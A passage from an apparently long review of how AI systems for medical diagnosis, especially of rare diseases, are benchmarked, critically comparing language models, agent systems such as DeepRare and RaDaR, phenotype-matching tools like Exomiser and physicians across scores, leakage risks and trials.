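Lim and colleagues attribute MediPhi's score to near misses, since pneumonia and bronchitis are close to bronchiectasis. But the score may have another cause, because MediPhi's list includes bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, which are all on the reference list. If the reference contained only bronchiectasis, GPT-4o would score 0.32 and MediPhi 0.22. The method therefore mostly rewards agreement with the reference list, which in DDXPlus comes from Dialogue's rule-based program and not from doctors.

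The choice of metric affects the rankings. MediPhi came 20th of the 22 models by top-5 accuracy (66.6%) but second by H-DDx score (0.353). Qwen3-235B, a far larger general model, ranked ten places lower by H-DDx score than by top-5 accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both measures, with 83.9% and 0.367. Lim and colleagues conclude that top-5 accuracy undervalues medically trained models, but MedGemma-27B, the other medically trained model they tested, rose by only one place. Many of the moves also reflect tiny differences. The models in 10th to 20th place by H-DDx score are all within 0.013 of each other, which is probably within sampling error on 730 patients.

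The ICD-10 hierarchy is only a rough guide to medical similarity. Tuberculosis and pneumonia both affect the lungs and can look alike, but they are in different chapters, so naming one for the other earns nothing. Angina and a heart attack are in the same section, so confusing them earns partial credit, even though the mistake could be fatal. The codes can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples gives lupus the code M34, which belongs to systemic sclerosis. *DDX-TRACE* avoids the hierarchy by having a judge label each listed disease as exact, acceptable or unmatched for that patient, but this brings back the uncertainty about the judge.

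### Models from late 2026

*KlinikeBench* (2026) tests 31 models on 333 simulated consultations. It scores whether the model made the right diagnosis, asked the essential questions and carried out the required clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 90.7% of the diagnoses right, compared with an average of 73.6% across models. But they met every requirement in only 29.4% and 28.8% of the consultations, respectively, compared with an average of 13.4%.

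The models that led on diagnosis didn't lead on the other parts. GPT-5.6 Sol asked the largest share of the essential questions (90.8%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the most required actions (53.8%). Opus 5.5 completed more of the required actions than Opus 5 (49.8% against 44.1%) but asked fewer of the essential questions (84.4% against 89.9%). A ranking by diagnosis alone would place the two Opus models equal and wouldn't show either of these differences.

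## Rare diseases in curated cases

Most tests of rare-disease diagnosis use curated cases, in which an expert has chosen the patient, confirmed the diagnosis and written up the findings. Curation gives researchers thousands of patients with diseases that a single hospital may never see. It also makes diagnosis easier, to a degree that varies between collections.

### One benchmark, two scores for GPT-4

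On RareBench's open-ended task, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 put the right disease first in 32.3% of 2,185 cases and in the top ten in 58.9%. On a subset of 75 cases, the figures were 52.0% and 82.7%.

Chen and colleagues chose the 75 cases to compare GPT-4 with doctors. They wanted good-quality records from the Beijing hospital that covered many organ systems, with several patients for each disease. The subset therefore covers only 16 of the full task's 421 diseases and includes none of the public cases. Every model they ran on both sets did better on the subset. The table gives top-1 accuracy without solved examples.

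| Model | All 2,185 cases | 75 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.3% | 52.0% |
| GLM4 | 19.1% | 37.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 14.6% | 36.0% |
| GLM3-Turbo | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2% | 16.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 5.0% | 9.3% |

Better records and the choice of the 16 diseases probably each explain part of the gap. If the 75 cases were independent, GPT-4's margin of error would be about 11 points, but a model that recognizes a disease in one patient will often recognize it in the next. In the extreme case, where it correctly diagnoses either all or none of the patients with a given disease, the test has only 16 independent results and the margin grows to about 24 points. A different set of 16 diseases could then have produced a score near 32%.

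Fifty specialists from 23 leading Chinese hospitals diagnosed 75 patients, with four doctors on each case. They named the right disease first 40.7% of the time unaided and 44.7% with books and web searches. GPT-4 scored 52.0% on the same patients, but the comparison isn't fair because the model received prepared phenotype lists while the doctors read the records. When GPT-4 worked from the record text, it scored 45.3%, a lead of less than one patient over the doctors who used books and web searches.

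GPT-4's lead was much larger at top-10, where it scored 80.0% from the text and the doctors with help scored 52.4%. The doctors' score rose by less than 8 points between top-1 and top-10, so they probably listed only a few diseases each. Some of GPT-4's lead at top-10 therefore comes from making more guesses.

### How Exomiser ranks diseases

RareBench compared GPT-4 with doctors, but specialist software for rare diseases, such as Exomiser, is older than any of these language models. Most comparisons with language models run Exomiser in phenotype-only mode, which uses no genetic data and ranks diseases by how well the patient's HPO terms match each disease's stored profile.

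Phenotype-matching tools usually give more weight to unusual findings and use the HPO hierarchy to give partial credit for near matches. As a simplified, invented example, suppose there are 8,000 diseases and we calculate information content with the formula from RareBench, using base-10 logarithms.

| Finding | Diseases with it | Information content |
|---|---|---|
| Copper ring in the eye | 8 | 3.0 |
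| Tremor | 800 | 1.0 |
| Abnormal movement (the broader term above tremor) | 4,000 | 0.3 |

A patient has the ring and a tremor, so a perfect match scores 4.0. Disease A's profile includes the ring, which matches exactly, and an unsteady walk, which shares only a broader term with tremor, so A scores 3.3 out of 4.0, or 83%. Disease B's profile includes tremor but no eye problem, so B scores 1.0, or 25%, and the tool ranks A first. Exomiser's own formula is more elaborate, but it also depends on how complete and accurate the disease profiles are.

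### Exomiser against seven language models

Reese and colleagues ran Exomiser and seven language models on 5,213 patients from 726 publications. Experts had recorded each patient as a phenopacket, a standard file that lists which findings the patient had and which doctors had ruled out. The researchers' software turned each file into a short text with the patient's sex, age, age at onset and findings. Unlike RareBench's phenotype lists, these texts include the ruled-out findings.

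A language model answers with disease names, while Exomiser returns codes from Orphanet or OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders. To mark both the same way, the researchers used Mondo, an ontology that links names and codes across disease catalogues. Software matched each name to a Mondo entry. An answer counted as correct if it was the recorded diagnosis, an equivalent entry, or a slightly broader one. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" was correct for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, a genetic disorder of bone growth. Without genetic data, neither kind of system could be expected to name the subtype.

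This avoids disagreements between human markers. In an earlier test on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two markers agreed on only 66% of 80 scores.

| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser (version 14.0.1) | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (July 2024) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B (November 2024) | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

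GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked between o1-preview and Meditron3. Medfound scored near zero, probably because it could not do the task in this form, since the version tuned for diagnosis was not available. Exomiser also came first in every subgroup, whether the researchers grouped patients by affected organ system or by number of recorded findings.

The matching software could not link 6% of the language models' answers to a diagnosis. If the same share of first-ranked answers went unmatched and all of those were correct, o1-preview would gain about 6 percentage points, half of its 12-point deficit to Exomiser in top-1 accuracy. So matching errors alone can't explain all of Exomiser's lead.

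Exomiser's 22-point lead at top-10 is less reliable, because the language models may have given shorter lists. In the ten-language study below, which used the same software to write its prompts, the models named about 5.5 diseases per patient on average. If o1-preview's lists were similar, the top-10 figures compare ten guesses from Exomiser with five or six from o1-preview.

### Could shared literature favor Exomiser?

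The test patients and much of the information in the disease profiles come from published reports. For a disease with only a few known patients, the same report may have supplied both, in which case Exomiser would be comparing a patient with a profile that already contained that patient's findings. The Monarch Initiative, which maintains Mondo, also developed Exomiser, and several of the researchers helped build it. The language models may also have an advantage, since the reports could be in their training data.

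Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested this on 2,000 patients from a later version of the same collection, which had grown to 10,374 cases. They built a simple phenotype-matching program so that they could control what went into it, and ran a "leave-source-out" control meant to stop patients from matching profiles built from their own reports. Phenotype matching still did better than small open language models on the rarest diseases. Shared literature therefore doesn't explain all of the advantage over weak models, but the control doesn't show how much of Exomiser's 12-point lead over o1-preview comes from shared literature.

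### The same patients in ten languages

Language models learn mostly from English text, so they might do worse in other languages. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) took 4,917 cases from the same collection, covering 360 diseases, and wrote each in English and nine other languages. They used expert translations of the HPO terms and a fixed template for the rest.

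| | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), top-1 | 19.9% | 16.9–20.6% |
| GPT-4o, top-3 | 27.0% | 25.4–28.6% |
| GPT-4o, top-10 | 31.2% | 28.5–32.1% |
| Meditron3-70B, top-1 | 15.4% | 13.4–16.9% |
| Meditron3-70B, top-3 | 20.9% | 19.9–24.0% |

The differences between languages were statistically significant but small. GPT-4o did best in Dutch and worst in Japanese. The scores exclude patients for whom GPT-4o gave no usable list, of whom there was one in English and 247 in Japanese. Counting those 247 as failures lowers the Japanese top-1 score from 16.9% to 16.1%.

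The result may not extend to ordinary medical notes in these languages. The prompts were lists of standard terms in a fixed template, and the models always answered in English. A Japanese doctor's notes would include nonstandard abbreviations and local phrasing. Chimirri and colleagues also included only patients whose findings all had translations.

### RareArena: before and after the decisive tests

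RareArena has two tasks, both using free-text cases drawn from published reports. In the screening task, the case text stops before any diagnostic tests, such as genome sequencing for a genetic disease or a search for the microbe in a rare infection, and the system has to suspect the disease. In the confirmation task, the text also includes the test results, which the system has to interpret.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* introduces *RaDaR*, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and reports top-5 accuracy of 42.5% on screening and 70.3% on confirmation. The researchers set aside 12,938 test cases covering 3,727 diseases, with at most three cases per disease so that a few well-documented diseases would not dominate the score.

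On screening, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 38.4%, DeepSeek-R1 35.5% and the medical model Baichuan-M2 28.5%. But RaDaR had an advantage because it had trained on 49,170 other RareArena cases. The comparison also left out the strongest commercial models. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 RareArena cases, and it named the right disease first in 75% of them when given the full case, though the sample and the marking were different.

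RareArena's original marking gives 2 points for the right disease, 1 for a broader category and 0 for anything else. RaDaR's developers made the rule stricter by accepting a category only if it contained fewer than ten diseases, which makes "metabolic disease with cataract" too broad. An answer more specific than the recorded diagnosis earns nothing. These rules are close to the Mondo method, but a GPT-4o judge applies them, and a small difference in what counts as "slightly broader" can change a score.

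RaDaR also trained on 104,666 synthetic cases, which other language models wrote from the findings listed for each disease in Orphanet and the HPO. Real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding them raised accuracy on these diseases by 7.3 points. This is a promising way to teach models about diseases with hardly any patients, but the synthetic cases draw on the same kind of disease profile as Exomiser. A benchmark built from the reports behind those profiles could therefore favor both RaDaR and Exomiser.

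### DermCase: rare skin disease with pictures

*Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DermCase, a benchmark of 6,354 cases from dermatology journals, with 26,030 images. Written cases of skin disease usually include a clinician's description of the rash, but DermCase leaves it out. The questions give the patient's history and test results and refer the model to the images for the skin findings. A language model extracted the cases, and a dermatologist who checked 50 of them judged 86% of the questions medically sound.

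The researchers tested 22 open models that accept images. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest top-1 accuracy, 26.1%. Most of the others scored below 16%, and the worst scored 4.3%. None was among the strongest commercial models of 2026, so these results don't show how well the best current AI can do.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to rarity, noting that MedGemma reached 71.8% on common skin conditions but its 4-billion-parameter version reached only 13.0% on DermCase. However, the first test offered 79 possible answers and the second offered no list, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a candidate list.

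Not all of the diseases in DermCase are rare. It covers 2,101 conditions, but its two most frequent diagnoses are basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which are common skin cancers. Journals publish cases of common diseases when they look unusual or appear in an unexpected place. DermCase is therefore mainly a test of unusual cases, and a low score could reflect difficulty with rare diseases or with unusual presentations of common ones. Scoring the two groups separately would help show which.

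The researchers also scored the models' lists of possible diagnoses, counting a listed disease as a match if a skin-image model placed its name close to one on the reference list. MedGemma-27B covered 61% of the reference diseases on average, but only 37% of the diseases it listed matched a reference disease. The measure is a rough guide, since it agreed with dermatologists' judgments of which of two diseases was closer to a third in 78% of comparisons.

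Further training on 5,154 DermCase cases produced relative gains in top-1 accuracy of 53% for MedGemma-27B and 152% for the smaller version. The test cases came from the same journals as the training cases, and the researchers did not test the retrained models on other data, where the gains may not hold. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary further training improved scores on familiar data but often lowered them on outside patients, including a rare-disease group from another hospital.

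### Newer scores on the 5,213 cases

In 2026, RaDaR scored 48.2% for top-5 accuracy, its main measure, on the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues had used. The top-5 accuracy of o1-preview must lie between its top-3 score of 31.2% and its top-10 score of 36.8%, so RaDaR is at least 11 percentage points better. The 23.6% reported for o1-preview is top-1 accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with RaDaR's score.

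The comparison with Exomiser is closer. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* ranks RaDaR above Exomiser on these cases. In the original study, however, Exomiser's top-5 score must lie between 46.3% and 58.5%, and RaDaR's 48.2% is near the bottom of that range. Unless Exomiser's actual score there was also near the bottom, the two studies must have run or scored Exomiser differently. RaDaR may also have been trained on some of the same published reports, and its developers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

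On RareBench, the ranking of systems depends on whether they are scored on top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Among the systems that RaDaR's developers ran on 1,196 RareBench cases, gpt-oss had the highest top-5 accuracy (55.0%), followed by RaDaR (53.9%). LIRICAL, an older phenotype-matching tool, had the highest top-1 accuracy. Researchers gathered some of RareBench's cases to test LIRICAL, which may have helped it.

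Jiang and colleagues made the most recent comparison on the rarest diseases. Their sample has about 920 patients with diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. All systems received the same findings.

| System | Top-1 accuracy on ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|
| Eight small open language models | At most 4.6% |
| Five medical language models | At most 7.6% |
| Exomiser, phenotype-only | 13.3% |
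| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026), reasoning off | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 22.4% |
| The researchers' phenotype-matching program | 25.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored far higher than the small models and about the same as the best phenotype-matching program, as their difference is within sampling error. It also scored higher than Exomiser, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Exomiser ranked genes in this test, and one gene can cause several diseases.

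The small models' scores fell from about 40% on less rare diseases to under 5% on rarer ones. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, scores fell only two- to sixfold. A few diseases with many patients therefore account for part of the apparent effect of rarity.

### When to trust the first suggestion

A system that is usually wrong can still be useful if its confidence scores show when it is probably right. A clinic could look only at the first suggestions with the highest scores and send the other patients for specialist review. Jiang and colleagues point out that if a system is right for a share *p* of all patients and answers for a share *c* of them, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed *p* ÷ *c*.

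The best small language model is correct for 4.6% of patients (*p* = 4.6%). If it answers only for the 10% of patients with the highest confidence scores, its accuracy can be at most 4.6 ÷ 10 = 46%, even if those scores rank its correct answers perfectly, so it can't reach 50%. Exomiser's *p* of 13.3% is above 10%, so it has no such limit, but it needs a good measure of confidence to reach 50%.

The gap between Exomiser's scores for its first and second diseases was a better guide to whether its first suggestion was right than the top score alone. The top score did not work, possibly because a patient with many distinctive findings can score highly against several diseases at once. For example, a patient whose two best matches score 0.90 and 0.89 has a higher top score than one whose matches score 0.60 and 0.40, but a less clear answer. When Jiang and colleagues used the gap to pick 10% of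 the ultra-rare cases, Exomiser's first suggestion was right for 29.0% of them, about twice its usual rate.

This is still wrong seven times out of ten. The gap also doesn't indicate whether the candidates include the right disease. The rare-disease test couldn't examine that problem because every patient's disease was in the catalogue, whereas a real clinic also sees patients whose disease nobody has described yet.

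### DeepRare: an agent system with search

DeepRare, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, is the best-known system used to argue for AI agents. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, it runs on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and has more than 40 tools. One part turns a patient's notes into standard terms, searches the web and medical sources, finds similar cases and runs phenotype-analysis software. If there is genetic data, another part ranks the patient's variants. The central model then drafts a list of possible diagnoses and checks each one against the evidence. If it rejects them all, it searches more deeply and tries again.

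DeepRare's developers tested it on nine datasets with 6,401 cases and 2,919 diseases. When every system received only phenotype lists, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy averaged 57.2%. The best of the 15 other systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, a model from early 2025, scored 23.8 percentage points lower. RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that DeepRare matched or beat leading diagnostic software.

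An average over nine datasets doesn't predict a model's accuracy at a particular hospital. When RaDaR's developers ran DeepRare on records from three Chinese hospitals, its accuracy was about 32%, 37% and 63%, lower than RaDaR's at all three.

DeepRare also outperformed five rare-disease physicians, each with at least ten years of experience, on 163 cases. It ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, and in the top five in 78.5%, compared with 65.6%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI. They received the same information as DeepRare, but specialists can normally examine the patient and ask for more tests.

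Ten specialists also checked DeepRare's references for 180 cases and rated 95.4% as accurate, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). "Accurate" here means reliable and relevant to the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can still have accurate references.

### Why some studies favor older tools and others favor agents

Reese and colleagues concluded that language models performed worse than Exomiser, while DeepRare's developers reported that their agent system beat the other systems they tested. Both findings can be right because the studies differ in their models, tools, data and patients.

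Newer and larger models are clearly better on the same kind of case. On ultra-rare diseases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored at least four times as high as any of the small models without search, and it no longer trailed phenotype matching by a statistically significant margin. The seven models in the 5,213-case comparison all date from 2023 to early 2025, so their deficit is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though it is good evidence about the models tested.

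**Search tools.** DeepRare's developers attribute its performance to its tools, and it did beat a stand-alone language model stronger than DeepSeek-V3, the model it runs on. But many of its test cases probably come from published reports, so its web search could find the report describing the very patient it is diagnosing. Jiang and colleagues criticize agent systems for lacking tests that guard against this. Solved cases can also account for much of a system's performance, as they did for MEDDxAgent. The developers of Deep-DxSearch, another agent system, attribute its gains on rare diseases to retrieving confirmed cases. DeepRare also runs phenotype-analysis software as one of its tools, which may explain some of its advantage over such software.

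Genetic data can matter more than the choice of system. On 4,877 patients from a British genome project, Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 82.6% when it had their sequences as well as their phenotypes. It scored 35.5% on the 5,213 cases, where it had only phenotypes. However, the two groups of patients were different, and the genome project's figure covers only patients for whom sequencing had found an answer. *RareCollab* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with genetic and clinical data. On patients from a US network for undiagnosed diseases, the system's top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy was 20 to 27 points higher than Exomiser's. With restricted databases, it ranked the right answer first for 39% of patients. Genetic data can't explain DeepRare's 57.2%, because that test used only phenotypes.

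Specialists scored 40.7% on RareBench's 75 records and 54.6% on DeepRare's 163 cases. The doctors and the conditions were different, but the size of the gap suggests that DeepRare's cases were easier. Scores of 57.2% on one collection and 35.5% on another therefore can't show which system is better.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of model generation, because Jiang and colleagues tested old and new systems on the same patients with the same information. The effect of search is the least certain. Researchers could measure it by running DeepRare on the 5,213 cases with and without its search tools, using the same language model each time and blocking each patient's source report from the search results. They would also need to rerun Exomiser with the source reports removed from its disease profiles, so that neither system could look up the patient it was diagnosing.

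## Hospital records, patients and working physicians

Unlike a curated case, a hospital record covers the whole stay, including problems unrelated to the rare disease. Tests on records are therefore closer to practice, but they still need a reference diagnosis for each patient. In the studies below, that diagnosis came from a treating doctor, a language model or the patient.

### Rare diseases mentioned in hospital notes

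*MIMIC-RD* starts with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large archive of records from one American hospital. The hospital's ICD billing codes aren't a reliable way to find rare diseases, because more than half of the codes in Orphanet, a rare-disease database, have no direct ICD equivalent. The researchers instead ran a language-model program over the notes that picks out possible rare diseases, checks whether each one is rare, and links it to Orphanet. To catch more diseases, they ran it once with settings for consistent output and once with settings for more varied output.

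The program found mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223 patients. Four medical students then read each mention in context and decided whether the patient had the disease. The researchers kept the mentions on which at least three students agreed, leaving 145 patients with 192 mentions of 120 diseases. The diagnoses are therefore those the hospital's doctors wrote down, as the students understood them.

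The same program turned the patients' discharge summaries into phenotype lists averaging 128 findings each, at least ten times as many as in most of RareBench's public sources. Five open models received these lists and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The table shows their accuracy per mention.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
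| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Llama's top-1 score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so its lead over Qwen could be due to chance. All five models date from 2023 to early 2025, and none was among the strongest commercial models even then, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models from late 2026 perform.

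The test may also be harder than a real diagnosis. A doctor reading the notes would know which finding brought the patient to the hospital, which began years ago, and which came from the treatment, but a list of 128 findings doesn't show this.

Patients may be admitted for something other than their rare disease. Suppose a woman with long-standing sarcoidosis comes in with a broken hip. Her notes mention sarcoidosis, so she could be in the benchmark. But most of her findings concern the hip, and no reader could be expected to work out the sarcoidosis from them. The researchers point out that nearly all patients had at least one finding from their disease's Orphanet profile, and conclude that the models mostly failed at ranking. But some findings appear in the profiles of more than 1,000 rare diseases, so one match is weak evidence for any particular disease. Patients whose disease the models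 found had many more findings from its profile than the other patients did. Separate scores for patients admitted because of their rare disease would show how much this matters.

### Full records, and records from other hospitals

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, gave their model the text of the record instead of a list. They trained RareSeek-R1, which has 70 billion parameters, on material that included 48,852 hospital records from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou and a platform that pools data from 82 hospitals in Tianjin. The patients were mostly young children. They accepted a diagnosis if the discharge summary stated it and the treating doctor or a specialist review supported it. They left out uncertain diagnoses, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

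The table compares RareSeek-R1's top-1 accuracy with Exomiser's. Exomiser can't read a record, so for the first three rows another program extracted the phenotypes.

| Test set | Cases | Diseases | Input to RareSeek-R1 | RareSeek-R1 | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the training institutions | 4,306 | 75 | Full record | 68.4% | 5.7% |
| Records from other hospitals | 283 | 21 | Full record | 71.9% | 4.6% |
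| Guangzhou patients with genetic sequencing | 147 | 109 | Full record | 31.2% | 12.9% |
| RareBench | 1,197 | Up to 405 | Phenotype list | 39.2% | 23.2% |
| The 5,213 curated cases | 5,213 | 378 | Phenotype list | 21.0% | 27.0% |

The second row is a limited external validation. None of those hospitals contributed training records, but they belong to the same Tianjin platform that supplied some of the training data, and the platform standardizes the records of all its hospitals. The set is also small and narrow. The 3.5-point rise is within its margin of error of about 5 points, and a different mix of diseases could also produce it, since accuracy on the first set was 28.6% for rare immune diseases and above 80% for rare tumors.

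The third row is more worrying because the model was right less than half as often as on the first set, even though these patients came from the Guangzhou hospital whose records it had trained on. The 4,306 records average 57 patients per disease, and the 147 average little more than one. Doctors also tend to order sequencing when a diagnosis is unclear, so these patients were probably harder to diagnose. Whatever the cause, a new hospital couldn't tell from the 68.4% or the 71.9% how well the model would do on a wide range of rare diseases.

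Another result raises doubts about the 68.4%. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came, it named the right disease first for 47.5% of patients. Removing the complaint from an otherwise complete record lowered accuracy to 46.3%, while removing the laboratory and imaging results lowered it only to 52.3%. A short complaint rarely points to one rare disease, so the model may have learned which diseases these hospitals see most often, or some complaints may have named a disease that another hospital had already diagnosed (diagnosis leakage).

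RareSeek-R1's score on the 4,306 records fell from 68.4% to 19.2% when it received only the phenotypes extracted from them. Exomiser also did poorly with extracted phenotypes. For patients with more than four findings typical of their disease, its top-5 accuracy was 13.4% with all the extracted findings and 42.7% with only the typical ones. No clinic could filter the findings this way, because it requires knowing the diagnosis, but the experiment shows how much irrelevant findings reduce Exomiser's accuracy.

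RaDaR's external validation was stricter, because none of its training cases came from a hospital's own records. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* reports its results at four hospitals. The patients had confirmed rare diseases, and clinical experts extracted the diagnoses by hand. If a record named the disease, the researchers cut it off just before the first mention. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

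| Hospital | Cases | Diseases | Full record | Extracted phenotypes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 152 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 18 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 10 | 84.1% | 55.6% |
| KK Women's and Children's, Singapore | 61 | 42 | 48.1% | Not reported |

Xijing's score has a margin of error of about 14 points, but sampling error can't explain the whole range. RaDaR did worst at the Singapore hospital, the only one outside China. Its top-5 accuracy on curated cases ranged from 42.5% to 70.3%, so real records are not always harder than curated ones. A full admission record may include test results that RareArena's screening cases leave out.

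### Telling rare diseases from common ones

Every patient in the tests above had a rare disease, so those tests can't measure false alarms. RareAlert (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a small language model built to estimate the risk that a patient has any rare disease, using only what a doctor would know at a first visit (age, sex, medical history and physical examination).

The researchers collected 158,666 cases, 38,737 of them rare, from published case reports and MIMIC-IV. They call the collection RareBench, but it is unrelated to the 2024 benchmark of the same name. They trained RareAlert on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%, where its c-statistic was 0.917. It flagged 77.8% of the patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of those without one, and 81.8% of the patients it flagged had one.

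About a quarter of the test patients had a rare disease. If only 1% did, as in the earlier example of a clinic with 10,000 patients, about 11% of RareAlert's alerts would be right.

Language models also assigned most of the labels. One extracted each final diagnosis, a second judged whether it matched an Orphanet disease, and a third re-examined the cases labeled common. Human reviewers checked only a sample of 1,000 cases, which the researchers used to refine the last step.

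The origin of the cases could also have helped the model. The researchers found the published reports by searching for rare disease names, while the MIMIC-IV cases came from one hospital's ordinary admissions. If most of the rare cases are journal reports and most of the common ones are hospital notes, a model can score well by telling the two kinds of text apart, as the pneumonia network did with X-rays from two hospitals. GPT-5 reached 0.905 without training on the collection, which is evidence against this explanation. But journals prefer striking cases, so the rare cases may also be easier to recognize than those a family doctor sees. None of the cases came from primary care, where the researchers want to use the system.

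The same group later tested a larger system in *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), using 1,287 outside cases, 371 of them rare, and 23 physicians from 10 hospitals. The system's first module does the same screening as RareAlert and caught 78.4% of the rare cases, almost exactly the earlier figure.

The system's false alarm rate probably rose, however. The paper reports screening accuracies of 76.4% to 82.9% across the system, the physicians alone and the physicians using the system. Even at 82.9%, the system would have been right about 1,067 patients. About 291 of those correct answers were for patients with a rare disease, which leaves at most 776 for the 916 patients without one. The system must therefore have raised false alarms for at least 15% of the patients without a rare disease, compared with 6.5% in the original test. If 1% of patients had a rare disease, at most about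 one alert in 20 would be correct.

Without help, the physicians caught only 36.9% of the rare cases, but by the same calculation they raised false alarms for no more than about 8% of the other patients. The system would find many patients whom doctors miss, but it would also lead to more unnecessary referrals.

### Could a model have shortened the wait?

RaDaR's developers also looked back at 113 patients from two of the Beijing hospitals who had a confirmed rare disease that nobody had suspected at their first visit. They gave the model each patient's record as it stood at every visit, asked for up to ten diseases, and noted when the right one first appeared. They compared this with the first visit at which a doctor recorded a suspicion of the disease or ordered a test specific to it.

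RaDaR listed the disease at an earlier visit than doctors suspected it for 61% of patients, and at the same visit for 26%. It missed the disease in the other 13%. On average it was 1.9 months ahead of the doctors. These patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms until doctors suspected the disease, but 40 of those months came before they reached either hospital. The model might save more time if local doctors used it, but the study has no records from that period.

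The 1.9 months is also an upper estimate of the time saved, because it assumes the doctors would have acted on a list of ten diseases as soon as the right one appeared. Doctors may suspect a disease before they write it down, too.

### A randomized trial with physicians

The same paper, published in June 2026, reports a randomized trial that tests whether doctors diagnose better with RaDaR. In January 2026, the researchers used social media to recruit 84 physicians from 28 hospitals who worked in internal medicine, pediatrics or neurology. Of these, 76 finished the trial, and half of those who finished had four years of experience or less.

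The 50 cases came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Each patient had a confirmed rare disease, and the researchers ended each case description before the diagnosis or any test that would confirm it. Each physician received five cases from their own specialty. They first diagnosed each case unaided, then again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

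| | Internet search only | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis in every five cases. Dropouts can't explain this gain. If each group began with the planned 42 physicians, six left the RaDaR group and two left the other. Counting all six as scoring zero would lower the RaDaR group's accuracy to 42%, still well above the other group's 28%.

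The physicians with RaDaR were also more often confident in a wrong diagnosis, which may lead a doctor to stop looking for the right one. They rated their confidence as high or very high in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for those without it. The physicians with RaDaR made fewer errors overall, but the published percentages imply about 60 confident errors in 180 cases with RaDaR and 39 in 200 without it.

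The researchers told the trial's search-only group not to use any language model, so the result shows that RaDaR is better than a search engine, but not that it is better than the general chatbots doctors can already use. All the patients had rare diseases, so physicians couldn't lose points by suspecting one too readily. The physicians spent under four minutes on a written case and could not examine the patient or order tests.

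### Doctors with help, and models without doctors

Two other studies compared doctors, a model, and doctors using the model. In the first, Yang and colleagues gave nine physicians 110 real records covering 12 neurological and metabolic diseases, with the diagnoses removed. Two weeks later, the physicians reread the records with RareSeek-R1's reasoning. This version of the model could look up links between genes, findings and diseases, and on its own it diagnosed 58.2% of the patients correctly.

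| Physicians (three in each group) | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Middle | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Senior | 57.6% | 67.0% |

Senior physicians working with the model did better than the physicians or the model alone. But the study had no control group that read the records twice without help, so some of the gain may come from the second reading.

In the *RareLens* study, physicians flagged 36.9% of rare cases on their own and 56.9% with the system's help, while the system alone flagged 78.4%. Physicians on their own both flagged the patient and included the right disease in their first diagnosis for 7.0% of rare cases, compared with 32.4% with the system's help and 52.3% for the system alone.

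These physicians gave their own answers before they saw the system's. After seeing the system's answers at the screening step, they corrected about half of their errors and changed 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. They might have relied on the system more if they had seen its answer first. That could help with the rare cases but would probably also cause more false alarms.

### Patients describing their own symptoms

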